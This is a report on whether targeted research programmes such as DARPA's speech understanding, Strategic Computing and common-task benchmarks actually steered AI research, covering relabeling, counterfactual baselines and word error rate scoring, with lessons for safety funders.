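# Do Targeted Research Programs Steer a Field? The Record in AI and Its Lessons for Safety Funders

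## What it means for a funder to steer a field

Governments, charities and companies that fund scientific research differ in how much say they give scientists over what to study. In an open call, researchers propose their own topics and the funder picks among the proposals, while in a targeted call the funder names the topic in advance. Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn targeted money since the 1960s, much of it from the US Department of Defense, and the topic has often been something that AI systems could not yet do. In a capability-gap program, the funder names something AI systems cannot do, or cannot do safely, and pays researchers to close that gap. In 1971, for example, the Department of Defense asked for a system that could understand connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and less than 10 percent error in meaning, within five years (Alspector and Dietterich,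 2020, *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*).

A funder steers a field when its program produces a lasting change in what researchers work on that would not have happened otherwise. The people who run targeted programs often want this as well as the funded result, and hope that researchers will stay with the problem and train students in it after the grants end. It is hard to tell whether a program has steered anyone. The most visible sign of success is a rise in papers that use the program's vocabulary, but this tends to appear whether or not researchers changed what they work on. Scientists who want the money have good reason to use the funder's terms in their proposals, and may not need to change their experiments. The sociologists Gläser and Laudel reviewed the research on how governance affects the content of science and concluded that little was known.

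### Forms a program can take

The best-known capability-gap programs in AI come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an agency within the Department of Defense. It began in 1958 as ARPA and has switched between the two names since. It is known for discontinuous new technologies. According to *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, people usually contrasted it with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which they considered more cautious.

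DARPA runs managed programs with milestones. A program manager designs each program, picks the teams and can cut or redirect them. The Computing Research Association's guide *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) gives the fixed list of questions used to judge a proposed program, including how much it will cost, who will care if it succeeds, and what "exams" at the middle and the end will check for success. Once the agency's leaders approve the idea, DARPA publishes a request for proposals called a Broad Agency Announcement, as a former manager explains in *The DARPA Model*. The manager can later use the exam results to justify dropping a team or changing its direction. Managers are appointed for two years, which may be extended to four, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, so the person who set the direction will often have left before anyone can see whether the researchers kept to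 it.

A targeted call gives the funder less control. The funder publishes a description of the topic (NIH calls this a request for applications, or RFA), reviewers choose among the applicants, and the winners then largely manage their own work. The funder mostly influences who applies and who wins.

With a prize, the sponsor publishes a task and pays whoever completes it or does it best. Entrants choose their own methods and usually cover much of their own costs. A prize can therefore attract people who would never write a grant proposal, but the sponsor has no control over what they do after the contest ends.

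A private donor can also set up an institute, which influences research through hiring. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) reports 2016 interviews with ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen. Five worked in two research centers funded mainly by ten-year grants from a single foundation with ties to a large Danish drug company. One of the five reported having money for "whatever I can think of". A scientist in the ordinary department nearby complained that the university recruited people within foundations' areas of interest while "the rest are being pushed out". Both accounts can be right, because an institute may leave its members free to choose their topics and still change the mix of topics at a university through whom it hires.

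### Steering and what resembles it

Relabeling means describing existing work in the funder's words while changing the work little. The best-documented case comes from outside AI. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) reports that before 2000, many scientists who worked at the scale of atoms and molecules had no use for the word "nanotechnology" and were happy to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. After President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, scientists began to stress the word in their proposals, and institutes increasingly added it to their names. People also applied the word to earlier work. Histories of nanotechnology now list the 1986 Nobel Prize in physics among its highlights, though the inventors of the scanning tunneling microscope did not mention nanotechnology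 when they accepted the prize. Eric Drexler, who had promoted the word since the 1980s, complained in *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003) that "work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology". Drexler was not neutral, since the scientists who took over the label had excluded his own program from it, but the renaming of institutes supports his claim.

Rip and Voß think the change went beyond names. Scientists who anticipate a funder's wishes, they write, "adjust their proposal in terms of content, and definitely in terms of terminology". Publishers also built journals around the label. They had launched 18 devoted to the nanoscale by 1998 and 165 by 2010, of which 142 were still appearing, and Rip and Voß expect such investments to outlast the excitement. So a name that researchers first adopt to attract funding can end up holding a real community together,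 and two years into a program it may be too early to conclude that the program has merely relabeled existing work.

Relabeling and steering can also be hard to separate in individual scientists. The Copenhagen interviews include people who "twist" a project to fit a foundation and people who switched topics to where the money was. In an in-between case, one center scientist explained that a group with ten projects under way will put forward those with the best chance in a given call, even if it would rather work on number nine. The projects existed before the call, but the call still affected which of them went ahead. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, separates strategies for acquiring resources from changes to the content of research. Relabeling is one of those strategies, while steering requires a change in content, though one application can involve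 both.

Research on a topic can also appear to shrink when only its descriptions change. NIH uses software that reads the text of its awards and sorts them into spending categories. In 2025 the agency required staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed the awards that kept their funding. Among projects in the category for minority health research, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, against 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. Blinded reviewers looked at a random 50 of the projects that had dropped out of the category and judged that 42 had met its definition the year before. Xie and colleagues could not tell from the edited text whether the research itself had changed.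 If a category's count can fall this far while funding continues, it can presumably also rise without any new research.

Two further things can look like the effect of a program. One is general growth of the field. If AI doubles in size, most topics within it will produce more papers, including those that nobody targeted. The other is default progress, meaning advances that would have come without the program, often from industry, and that close the gap the program was meant to close. Around 1990, for instance, DARPA helped pay for specialized chips to run neural networks, the learning systems behind most of today's AI, but ordinary digital chips improved so fast that they overtook the specialized ones. Someone who checked only whether computers had become fast enough for neural networks would have seen the gap closing and might have wrongly credited the specialized chips.

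### Four tests

Four questions separate steering from the things that resemble it.

1. Did existing researchers move to the topic?
2. Did newcomers enter?
3. Did the change outlast the money?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

To find out whether a grant changed what researchers work on, an evaluator has to compare everything they published before and after it. The Research on Research Institute did this for Norwegian and Swiss grants in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* Papers that credit a targeted grant have a distinctive focus, but the grant winners' output as a whole shifts only a little, and about as much as it does under open calls. An evaluator who read only the papers that credit the grants would have greatly overestimated the steering. The credits are also unreliable. Basken's *Stop crediting us when we didn't fund you, NIH tells researchers* describes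 studies of human participants credited to a grant that did not allow such research.

A targeted call can attract outsiders, or students choosing their first topic, even if established researchers don't change topics, so its effect on newcomers needs to be considered separately. Economists have begun to do this. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, a study of US Department of Energy grants, covers both whether scientists change focus in response to targeted calls and which calls best attract new researchers.

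Nobody can tell whether a program's effect on a field will last while the program is still paying for research. *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a blog post, recounts how social scientists at Lancaster University asked whether nanoscientists would just go back to being chemists and physicists if the big nanotechnology initiatives dried up and the prefix "nano" doomed an application to failure.

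Whether the change would have happened anyway is the hardest of the four to settle. Topics rise and fall without targeted money, and scientists change direction for many reasons, which Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* explores through interviews with 21 biomedical researchers. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline. RoRI's *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* uses the rate at which topics change under non-targeted grants. Other studies match applicants with similar scientists who never applied, and measure how similar the text of each group's papers is to the text of the call.

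### An invented count

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ from the headline figure. Suppose 100 papers a year use the name of some topic when a program begins, and 300 a year use it at the program's height. In its annual report, the funder would say that the topic had tripled. Now suppose someone reads all the papers, looks up what their authors did before, and checks the topic again some years after the funding has ended.

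| Where the 200 extra papers come from | Papers a year | Lasting steering |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field grew by 60 percent | 60 | 0 |
| Old work under the new name | 90 | 0 |
| Newcomers | 20 | 20 |
| Researchers who moved from other topics | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 35 |

The topic would have gained 60 papers by growing 60 percent from 100, in line with the field. Another 90 come from authors who were already doing the same work under a different name. The remaining 50 are by people new to the topic. Half of the movers then return to their old subjects when the grants stop, which takes away 15 papers and leaves 35, or 17.5 percent of the rise.

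The figure of 35 rests on assumptions, and the weakest is that none of the remaining people would have come without the program. If 10 of the 20 newcomers' papers came from students who would have chosen the topic anyway, the lasting effect falls to 25 papers a year. Thirty-five is much smaller than 200, but it is still a large effect on a topic that used to have 100 papers a year, and a funder might be well satisfied with it.

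### Why funders and grantees are weak witnesses

Most accounts of what a program achieved come from the funder or from people it paid. They are often good evidence about who worked on what, but weak evidence about what would have happened otherwise. An old defense study shows why. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense examined its own research spending, and its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the results in *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Teams of specialists traced the new technology in 20 weapon systems back to 710 research events, each consisting of a novel idea and the work that tested it. Between 1946 and 1963 the department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion in the same areas. The teams found that 95 percent of the knowledge used had come from work the department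 had supported, directly or indirectly, though it had provided only about 60 percent of the money. The department said it would keep asking for resources to fund such research.

The 95 percent may well be accurate, but it cannot show whether industry would have paid for the research instead, or how much later the ideas would have come. A department that pays for research where it expects to build weapons will naturally find its own money behind the weapons it builds. NSF, which funds research without a set application, responded with its own study, TRACES. It traced civilian inventions back in time and classed about 70 percent of the research behind them as non-mission work, the kind NSF funds. Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore compared the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). The studies covered different technologies over different spans of time and sorted research events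 by different rules, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but each gave its agency a reason to keep funding what it already funded.

The public knows DARPA's history in AI largely through similar accounts. Alspector and Dietterich describe a "DARPA Way", in which a manager and the research community set a challenge and a performance target but leave the methods open, and they credit it with rapid advances in four lines of machine learning. In their acknowledgments, they thank DARPA for its support and the program manager Dave Gunning in particular for helping to organize the project. They write that DARPA's deep learning program, which began in 2009, succeeded after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a huge margin in 2012. They also attribute the revolution in deep learning to larger data sets, better algorithms and faster processors. They don't estimate what would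 have happened without the program, and it would be hard for people involved in it to do so.

Testimony from grantees has the same gap, even when it is candid and detailed. In the same article, Daphne Koller recalls being a very young faculty member at Stanford when Gunning first funded her. The field then relied mostly on symbolic logic. Koller came from probabilistic modeling, wanted to apply it to complex, structured data, and persuaded Gunning that it would work. Her methods did so well that DARPA wrote them into the announcement of its next program, and she credits the agency with "both a catalyst and the support" for an important shift in machine learning. Her account is hard to reconcile with the claim in DARPA's *Program Managers* that "every DARPA success begins as an idea seeded by a program manager". Koller had her idea before she was funded, and by her account she steered the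 funder at least as much as it steered her. The grants probably helped the idea spread, since they supported the students who developed it, but she could not observe how far it would have spread without the grants.

Grantees may also hope for another grant, and the ones who get asked tend to be those who stayed and did well, so people who tried the topic and left seldom appear in a retrospective. Kladakis and colleagues acknowledge that scientists can mistake the causes of their own success or failure, and that interviews can establish only how funding seems to have affected them.

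## ARPA's early AI programs, 1963–1993

ARPA's first AI grants did not target a specific research gap. In 1962 the agency opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work as partners. According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), his rule was "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 his office gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million (more than $20 million in 2023 dollars), and much of it went to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. For the next three decades, leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received grants of two to three million dollars a year with few conditions.

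The fullest account of how the office worked is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book, quarreled with the two historians over control of its conclusions, and withdrew funding before they finished, so they had less reason than most commissioned historians to please their sponsor. By their account, Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for the 1963 project, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct it. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, said of ARPA in the 1960s that "they didn't have any control over the money they'd given us". His group told the agency in general terms what it would do, then did what it thought was right.

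Grantees also helped set ARPA's agenda. Edward Feigenbaum had worked on ARPA projects since 1964, first at Berkeley and then at Stanford, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989). He remembered meetings in the early 1970s at which 20 or 30 grantees talked science for a few days and "helped the ARPA people plan their next year or two of projects". He admitted that outsiders saw an "in" group and that students of Newell or Minsky belonged to it.

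Licklider pushed for interactive computing and for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but he did so mostly by picking people who already agreed with him. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, had worked out time-sharing in 1958, four years before Licklider's office existed. ARPA probably had more effect on who entered the field, since it built up eight university centers and paid for their graduate students. It is hard to say how many of those students would have gone into AI without ARPA. The agency was a main source of money for American computer research through most of the 1960s and 1970s, so there is no comparable group of researchers who worked without its support.

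### Military relevance on paper

In 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Defense Department from paying for research with no direct military purpose. Congress repealed it the following year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. AI researchers now had to explain what their work would do for the armed forces. By Feigenbaum's account they were bad at it, because what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble".

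He recalled that DARPA's staff found the researchers' attempts at military justifications silly and wrote the justifications themselves, attaching them as the proposals went to the agency's front office. Stanford's copies did not contain these passages, and Feigenbaum's group never saw them. He said the only people who did were students who later obtained the documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

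This is the clearest case of relabeling in the record of AI funding, and the funder's own employees did it. Nanotechnology researchers in the 1990s had to put the new word in their own proposals, but at Stanford the research, the researchers and the text of their proposals stayed the same. The new description was only for the people who approved the budget. Feigenbaum was speaking almost two decades later, but he had little to gain from the story, and Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office around 1970, told a similar one from the funder's side. Roberts said that the submissions to Congress about AI "were written so that the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations".

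Roberts also said that the amendment had made his office support more development work relative to research. Basic research received about 60 percent of the office's money in the early 1970s and 42 percent in the 1980 budget, with the rest going to applied research. Some of that shift may also have been relabeling, since an official can move a project from "research" to "exploratory development", two of the Defense Department's numbered spending categories, without changing the project. But some of it was real, and most of that came after George Heilmeier became director of DARPA in 1975.

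The agency still asks Heilmeier's list of questions about proposed programs, including the one about "exams" at the middle and the end. He read the AI proposals himself and often decided that the work had too little structure to fund. When a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get the money to good people and ask no questions, he called that irresponsible. He cut basic research and promoted a simulated Navy command center and computers built to run LISP, the main programming language of AI. Roland and Shiman write that he forced some useful reforms. Researchers whose work already had military uses, such as the networking specialist Robert Kahn, had no trouble with his questions. The pressure eased after Heilmeier left in 1977. His successor did not share his pessimism about AI, and Kahn took over the computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow again.

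### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976

ARPA had already tried a more demanding way of funding AI. In 1971, two years after John Pierce of Bell Laboratories publicly attacked research on speech recognition, it started the five-year speech program, whose goal was a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary and less than 10 percent error in meaning. Roberts had asked a study group of researchers, chaired by Newell, to work out what was feasible. Newell's university then became the largest contractor, so some of the people who set the targets also tried to meet them.

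The study group defined its targets carefully. Only errors of meaning counted, so a system could miss a "the" without penalty if it still gave the right answer. A system could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, far more than the computers of the day could execute in a second, so the targets did not require real-time responses. The specification, which Alspector and Dietterich quote, also allowed a "task-oriented grammar, within a constrained task", so designers could restrict the sentences users were allowed to say.

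These terms suited AI researchers, who believed that a machine could use knowledge of grammar and of the subject under discussion to make up for errors in recognizing sounds. Carnegie Mellon, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), and the System Development Corporation, working with the Stanford Research Institute, worked on complete systems, while other groups studied the sounds of speech. The contracts were large. BBN's two-year contract was worth $1,041,261, according to the cover of its 1976 progress report, *Speech Understanding Systems*.

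A proposal from the middle of the program shows how the call affected people already working on speech. In Stanford University's *A Proposal for Speech Understanding Research* (1973), Arthur Samuel, known for a checkers program that improved with practice, asked for about $225,000 over two years so that work already under way could be "continued and extended with broadened aims". He proposed to keep using a method from the checkers program that he had already tried on speech. It used tables with an entry for every combination of a few measurements, and each entry counted how often that combination had occurred with the right answer.

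Although this looks like relabeling, Samuel also offered to tie the work more closely to ARPA's program and to keep the other contractors supplied with working versions of his programs, which would turn raw sound into likely speech sounds for their systems to interpret. Had ARPA agreed, his methods would have stayed the same, but the work would have had a different purpose and served different people. A count of projects would not show a partial shift like this.

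#### How the Carnegie Mellon systems worked

Carnegie Mellon built several systems on different principles. Hearsay came closest to the idea that had inspired the program. Its separate modules each had one kind of knowledge. One might propose syllables that fitted a stretch of sound, another might propose words made of those syllables, and another might use grammar to guess the next word. The modules communicated through a shared store called the blackboard rather than calling on one another directly. Each posted its guesses there with a rating, and the others could build on them, contradict them or raise their ratings. The system kept working on the most promising guesses until it had a reading of the whole sentence. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues present it in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* both as a solution to the speech problem and as a general way to make independent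 programs cooperate.

James Baker, a graduate student, took another route with his system, Dragon. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a random process. The process moves through a chain of states, such as the successive sounds of a word, and produces a bit of audible signal from each. A computer can estimate the probabilities of the moves and signals from recorded speech. The states are "hidden" because a listener has only the signal. To recognize a sentence, the computer works forward through the recording, keeping only the most probable path to each state, and at the end picks the most probable path overall. Dragon needed no separate modules for syllables and grammar because a single network held all of that knowledge, but it examined every path and was very slow.

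Bruce Lowerre, also at Carnegie Mellon, combined ideas from both in Harpy. He compiled the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar into one network of about 15,000 states, in which every path represented a permitted sentence. Unlike Dragon, Harpy dropped any path that scored much worse than the current best. This method, now called beam search, could discard the right answer if its beginning scored poorly, but it saved much computation.

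#### A disputed success

Harpy met the targets in the final tests in 1976, and Hearsay-II came second. Harpy handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words from five speakers, each of whom had first read it 20 to 30 sentences so that it could adjust to their voice. It got the meaning wrong in 5 percent of sentences, half the rate the study group had allowed, and used about 28 million instructions per second of speech, less than a tenth of the allowance.

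Harpy's 95 percent score depended heavily on its grammar. Users could ask about documents in a collection, in sentences of fixed kinds, and at a typical point in a sentence only about 33 words could come next. The other contractors had chosen harder problems. The MIT speech scientist Dennis Klatt compared the finished systems in 1977 and found that BBN's, which allowed about 196 possible next words, had understood 44 percent of its sentences. The difference between 95 and 44 percent is therefore weak evidence about which team had better methods. The teams had the same target, but each could make its task easier by permitting fewer sentences.

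The target did not limit how restrictive the grammar could be, and people who had hoped for a machine that could follow ordinary spoken English had reason to be disappointed. Harpy was also slow. A standard laboratory computer of the early 1970s executed less than a million instructions a second, so Harpy would have needed about half a minute or more for each second of speech. Roland and Shiman write that no system came close to understanding speech in real time, that Heilmeier canceled the planned follow-on work, and that DARPA withdrew from the field. They also say the program failed to reach its benchmarks, which is wrong if the benchmarks were the 1971 numbers. Heilmeier seems to have judged the program by whether the armed forces could use the result, but the study group had not set out to produce something they could use.

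#### What survived

Alspector and Dietterich count the program as a success on other grounds. The blackboard became a reusable design for complex problem-solving systems, and hidden Markov models came to dominate speech recognition. Speech recognizers were still using beam search, Harpy's shortcut, decades later.

It is less clear how much of this ARPA caused. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center serving the Defense Department, had worked out the theory of hidden Markov models in the 1960s. IBM was building statistical speech recognizers with its own money in the same years as the ARPA program, and Baker went to work there in the mid-1970s. Speech recognition would very probably have turned to statistical methods without ARPA. The program paid for a place where a student could test the statistical approach against rivals on the same problem. That approach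 lasted, but it owed little to the theory of "understanding" behind the program.

There is better evidence that the program kept researchers working on speech. After DARPA's money stopped, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT continued, and in 1978 and 1979 they concluded that speech sounds were much easier to analyze than most experts had believed. When DARPA returned to speech in the 1980s, it could draw on that work and on an existing research community.

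### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with something like human intelligence. A new institute in Tokyo ran it with researchers on loan from the large electronics companies. The project relied on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules from which the computer derives answers, and on special machines with many processors to run such programs quickly. The institute built the machines, but ordinary computers had improved so much by the time the project ended in 1992 that companies had little reason to adopt the institute's.

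Roland and Shiman, historians of the American side, conclude that the project contributed significantly to Japan's computing infrastructure but did not put the country ahead of the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. They add that even some supporters of the American program thought the Japanese had been on the wrong path from the start. They are judging national rivalry, and do not address what the researchers on loan did when they returned to their companies, which would be the best evidence of whether the project steered anyone.

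Kahn had wanted a larger computing budget since 1979 because he thought that microelectronics, parallel computers (which split a problem among many processors) and AI were all close to major advances. The announcement of the Japanese project immediately gave him another argument, and it helped Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, persuade Congress. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the resulting program, Strategic Computing, between 1983 and 1993.

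Kahn and Cooper disagreed about what to promise. Kahn wanted to build up a broad base of technology and see what it made possible. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that he thought it rather futile to name applications in advance, while Cooper understood that the agency would have to name some to get the money. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". It included three military applications, which Cooper had insisted on: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It also set targets for their components, some of them precise, such as recognizing 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker.

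#### How DARPA judged progress

Contractors could take years to finish a component, so program managers needed a way to judge the work in the meantime. Allen Sears, a naval officer with a doctorate in computer science, ran the work on speech and on expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. He seldom visited laboratories. About twice a year he gathered his project leaders, often at a resort, and each reported to the whole group. Nobody wanted to look idle in front of colleagues, so they usually found some progress to report.

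The grantees kept a "code of silence" and did not embarrass one another in front of the manager, so he had to watch the audience as well as the speaker, looking for nervousness, perspiration and talks that lost the audience. Koch and Peterson take this as evidence that program managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess what they were funding. Roland and Shiman are less harsh. They describe Sears as a capable manager who taught himself the subject, and they think an attentive manager could form a sound opinion in this way. But such meetings showed a manager only which projects the other grantees respected, and he had no way to discover a mistaken belief they all shared.

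In the case of expert systems, they probably did share one. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had built the first successful expert system in the 1960s, to identify molecules from laboratory measurements, and by the mid-1980s one company estimated that another such system was saving it $40 million a year. Strategic Computing set out to build a general version, a "shell" with built-in reasoning procedures that would need only the facts and rules of a new subject. DARPA hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both with close ties to Feigenbaum and Stanford. Though neither company made a dramatic breakthrough, Sears renewed both contracts in 1986.

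Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office in 1987. He had already argued in print that expert systems relied on clever specialized programming, with no general principle behind them, which implied that nobody could build a general shell. On a trip to the West Coast, he gave each project leader 15 minutes or less in a hotel dining hall to justify their funding. IntelliCorp's research leader, Richard Fikes, called the review "Kafkaesque". Schwartz told IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to expect no funding after their current contracts. Teknowledge's shell came in late and did not sell, partly because it ran in LISP while customers were moving to C, and both companies went back mainly to custom work. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's project, later wrote that expert systems of that generation had no hope of producing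 robust, general, human-like intelligence.

#### The AI winter of the late 1980s

The skepticism went well beyond one office. Builders of expert systems had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand, and the systems could make absurd mistakes when a fact was missing. Koch and Peterson retell the case of a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the fact that men could not have one. Cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for LISP machines, investors lost patience with the start-ups, and many researchers left for industry. John Makhoul, who worked on speech at the time, said that "AI" became a dirty word. People in the field call such a collapse of funding and confidence an AI winter.

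Schwartz compared DARPA's usual approach to swimming toward a fixed destination whatever the current. He preferred to surf, watching for promising research and putting his modest budget into it. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He protected speech recognition, which had measurable results, and started small programs on neural networks and machine learning just as interest in them was reviving elsewhere. In this report's terms, DARPA usually tried to steer a field, while Schwartz bet on default progress. A funder who takes Schwartz's approach will usually have more successes to report, but will find it harder to show that the money made a difference.

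### What Strategic Computing changed

The results were uneven, as this summary of Roland and Shiman's findings shows.

| Part of the program | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words of continuous speech, any speaker | Met |
| Natural language | Computers that can take questions and commands in English | Exceeded the plan's milestones |
| Expert systems | A general shell running 30,000 rules | Not achieved; custom systems instead |
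| Vision | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Goal dropped by 1987 |
| Navy battle management | Help with planning and fleet readiness | Two systems that the Navy used |
| Pilot's assistant | Cooperating expert systems in the cockpit | Some useful parts; canceled |
| Self-driving vehicle | Driving and planning a route without a human | Canceled; related research vehicles continued |

The Navy system could do in 90 minutes planning work that took the Pacific Fleet's staff about 15 hours. It covered a narrow subject that experts could describe in rules, and it did not need computer vision. The vision work lacked these advantages, and faster computers were not enough to make it succeed. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, suggests that the program may have run into bottlenecks that nobody could have overcome at the time. Congress also cut the budget. DARPA had expected $142 million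 for the program in 1986, but only about $104 million was effectively available, and some insiders blame the cuts for the disappointments. The cuts may explain why the work on parallel computers slowed down, but they explain less about the general shell, since DARPA had renewed both contracts while money was short.

Researchers could meet Strategic Computing's targets without changing their methods, and some of the work clearly predated the program. One part of the Navy project continued a Carnegie Mellon system from the 1970s. A project to analyze reconnaissance photographs continued work begun in 1981, and one to analyze radar images started before DARPA announced the program. Newell had worked on the Carnegie Mellon system, which was meant to run the below-decks work of an aircraft carrier. It succeeded technically, but the Navy never put it to that use. When a colleague asked Newell how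 much AI the system contained, he answered "none". According to Roland and Shiman, he no longer considered work to be AI once somebody had applied it. A researcher with that attitude could work on a military application for years without changing what he considered his research.

The strongest case for steering is in parallel computing. DARPA paid for several experimental designs and then bought machines for researchers to use. The best known was the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 64,000 small processors built by the company Thinking Machines. DARPA placed at least 16 of the second model with laboratories and other organizations. The machines proved very hard to program, and the company eventually stopped making hardware. But researchers had shown that such designs could work on real problems, and interest in them outlasted the program. DARPA's own direction changed too. Danny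 Hillis had invented the Connection Machine for AI, but by 1987 the DARPA manager in charge wanted it for faster scientific calculation.

The program also brought people into the field. By the fall of 1988 DARPA was supporting work at 28 universities, and it estimated that it had helped students earn 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates in computer science. These are DARPA's own figures, and some of those students would have found other support. In speech recognition, the Carnegie Mellon group had a system by 1987 that recognized 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy. Harpy had handled a vocabulary of that size 11 years earlier, but only for speakers it had adjusted to and sentences it allowed. Hidden Markov models were central to progress in speech recognition during the 1980s. Researchers had switched to this method, but they did not take it from DARPA's plan. DARPA began giving its speech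 contractors common tests in 1987.

Strategic Computing never formally ended. By the late 1980s DARPA's managers could see that it would not produce intelligent machines, and they turned the remaining effort toward fast scientific computing under the name "high performance computing". DARPA kept funding the work through the old budget line. Roland and Shiman write that the goal had changed while the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noticed the switch, but Congress did not ask DARPA to account for the original program.

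## Shared tests in speech and language research, 1985–2001

Strategic Computing's method of testing speech recognizers outlasted the rest of the program. Researchers across AI later adopted it, and it has a better claim to have steered a field than anything else DARPA did in AI. DARPA's managers developed the method even though their own agency considered the subject a risky investment, largely because of two attacks by one man.

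John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, turned to machine translation after one of its pioneers had given up on its main goal. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to research the subject full-time, argued in a harsh 1960 survey that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible, because choosing the right meaning of a word often takes knowledge of the world that a computer could not have. His best-known example was "The box was in the pen", where a reader has to know that boxes do not fit inside writing pens. He also thought that human translators gave better value. According to Hirst's (2013) history of the field, a US National Academy of Sciences committee under Pierce reached the same conclusion in 1966.

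Pierce was harsher about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline", and said that people sold such schemes with deceit and glamor. Koch and Peterson write that his criticism largely killed interest in funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, from 1970 to 1986, apart from ARPA's speech program of the 1970s. Their end date is slightly late, since BBN again had a DARPA contract for speech recognition from April 1985, according to the final report by Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*. Still, officials who wanted money for speech research in the 1980s had to answer Pierce. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to one of those officials, calls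 their answer "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

### How a shared test works

In what DARPA called the common task method, every team worked on the same task with the same training data. The teams were scored by the same automatic measure on the same unseen test data, and they had to explain their methods afterward.

In the tests that began in 1987, systems had to turn spoken sentences about Navy operations into text. BBN wrote about 2,800 sentences from some 950 patterns, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Texas Instruments then recorded people reading them, and the National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) distributed the recordings as a collection called Resource Management. About half of the collection was for building systems and the rest was for testing them.

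Withholding the test data matters most because a recognizer with enough adjustable parts can learn the peculiarities of the recordings its designers worked with, and will then do well on those recordings and badly on new ones. So NBS chose the test sentences itself and sent them out shortly before results were due. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rule that nobody could use test material to tune a system.

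The test material was not fully secret at first. Both contractors in the first test already had the written text of every sentence in the collection. Some of their grammars, which specified what words could follow each word, had been fitted to those sentences, including the test sentences. The rule also allowed teams to rerun the same test material to compare different designs. Pallett, who ran the tests at NBS, acknowledged that doing this often enough amounted to training on the test.

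#### Word error rate

The score had to be one that a computer could work out without anyone judging what a sentence meant. A program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript, the reference, and counts three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of a right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. With N words in the reference,

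word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says, "List the ships that are in the Gulf and show me the speed of each one that left port today", which is 20 words. The system returns, "List the ship that are in Gulf and show me the speed of each one that left the fort today". It has made two substitutions ("ship" and "fort"), one deletion ("the" before "Gulf") and one insertion ("the" before "fort"). Four errors in 20 words give a word error rate of 20 percent. The system got 17 of the 20 words right, or 85 percent, so the error rate and the share of correct words need not add up to 100 percent. A system that inserts enough words can have an error rate above 100 percent.

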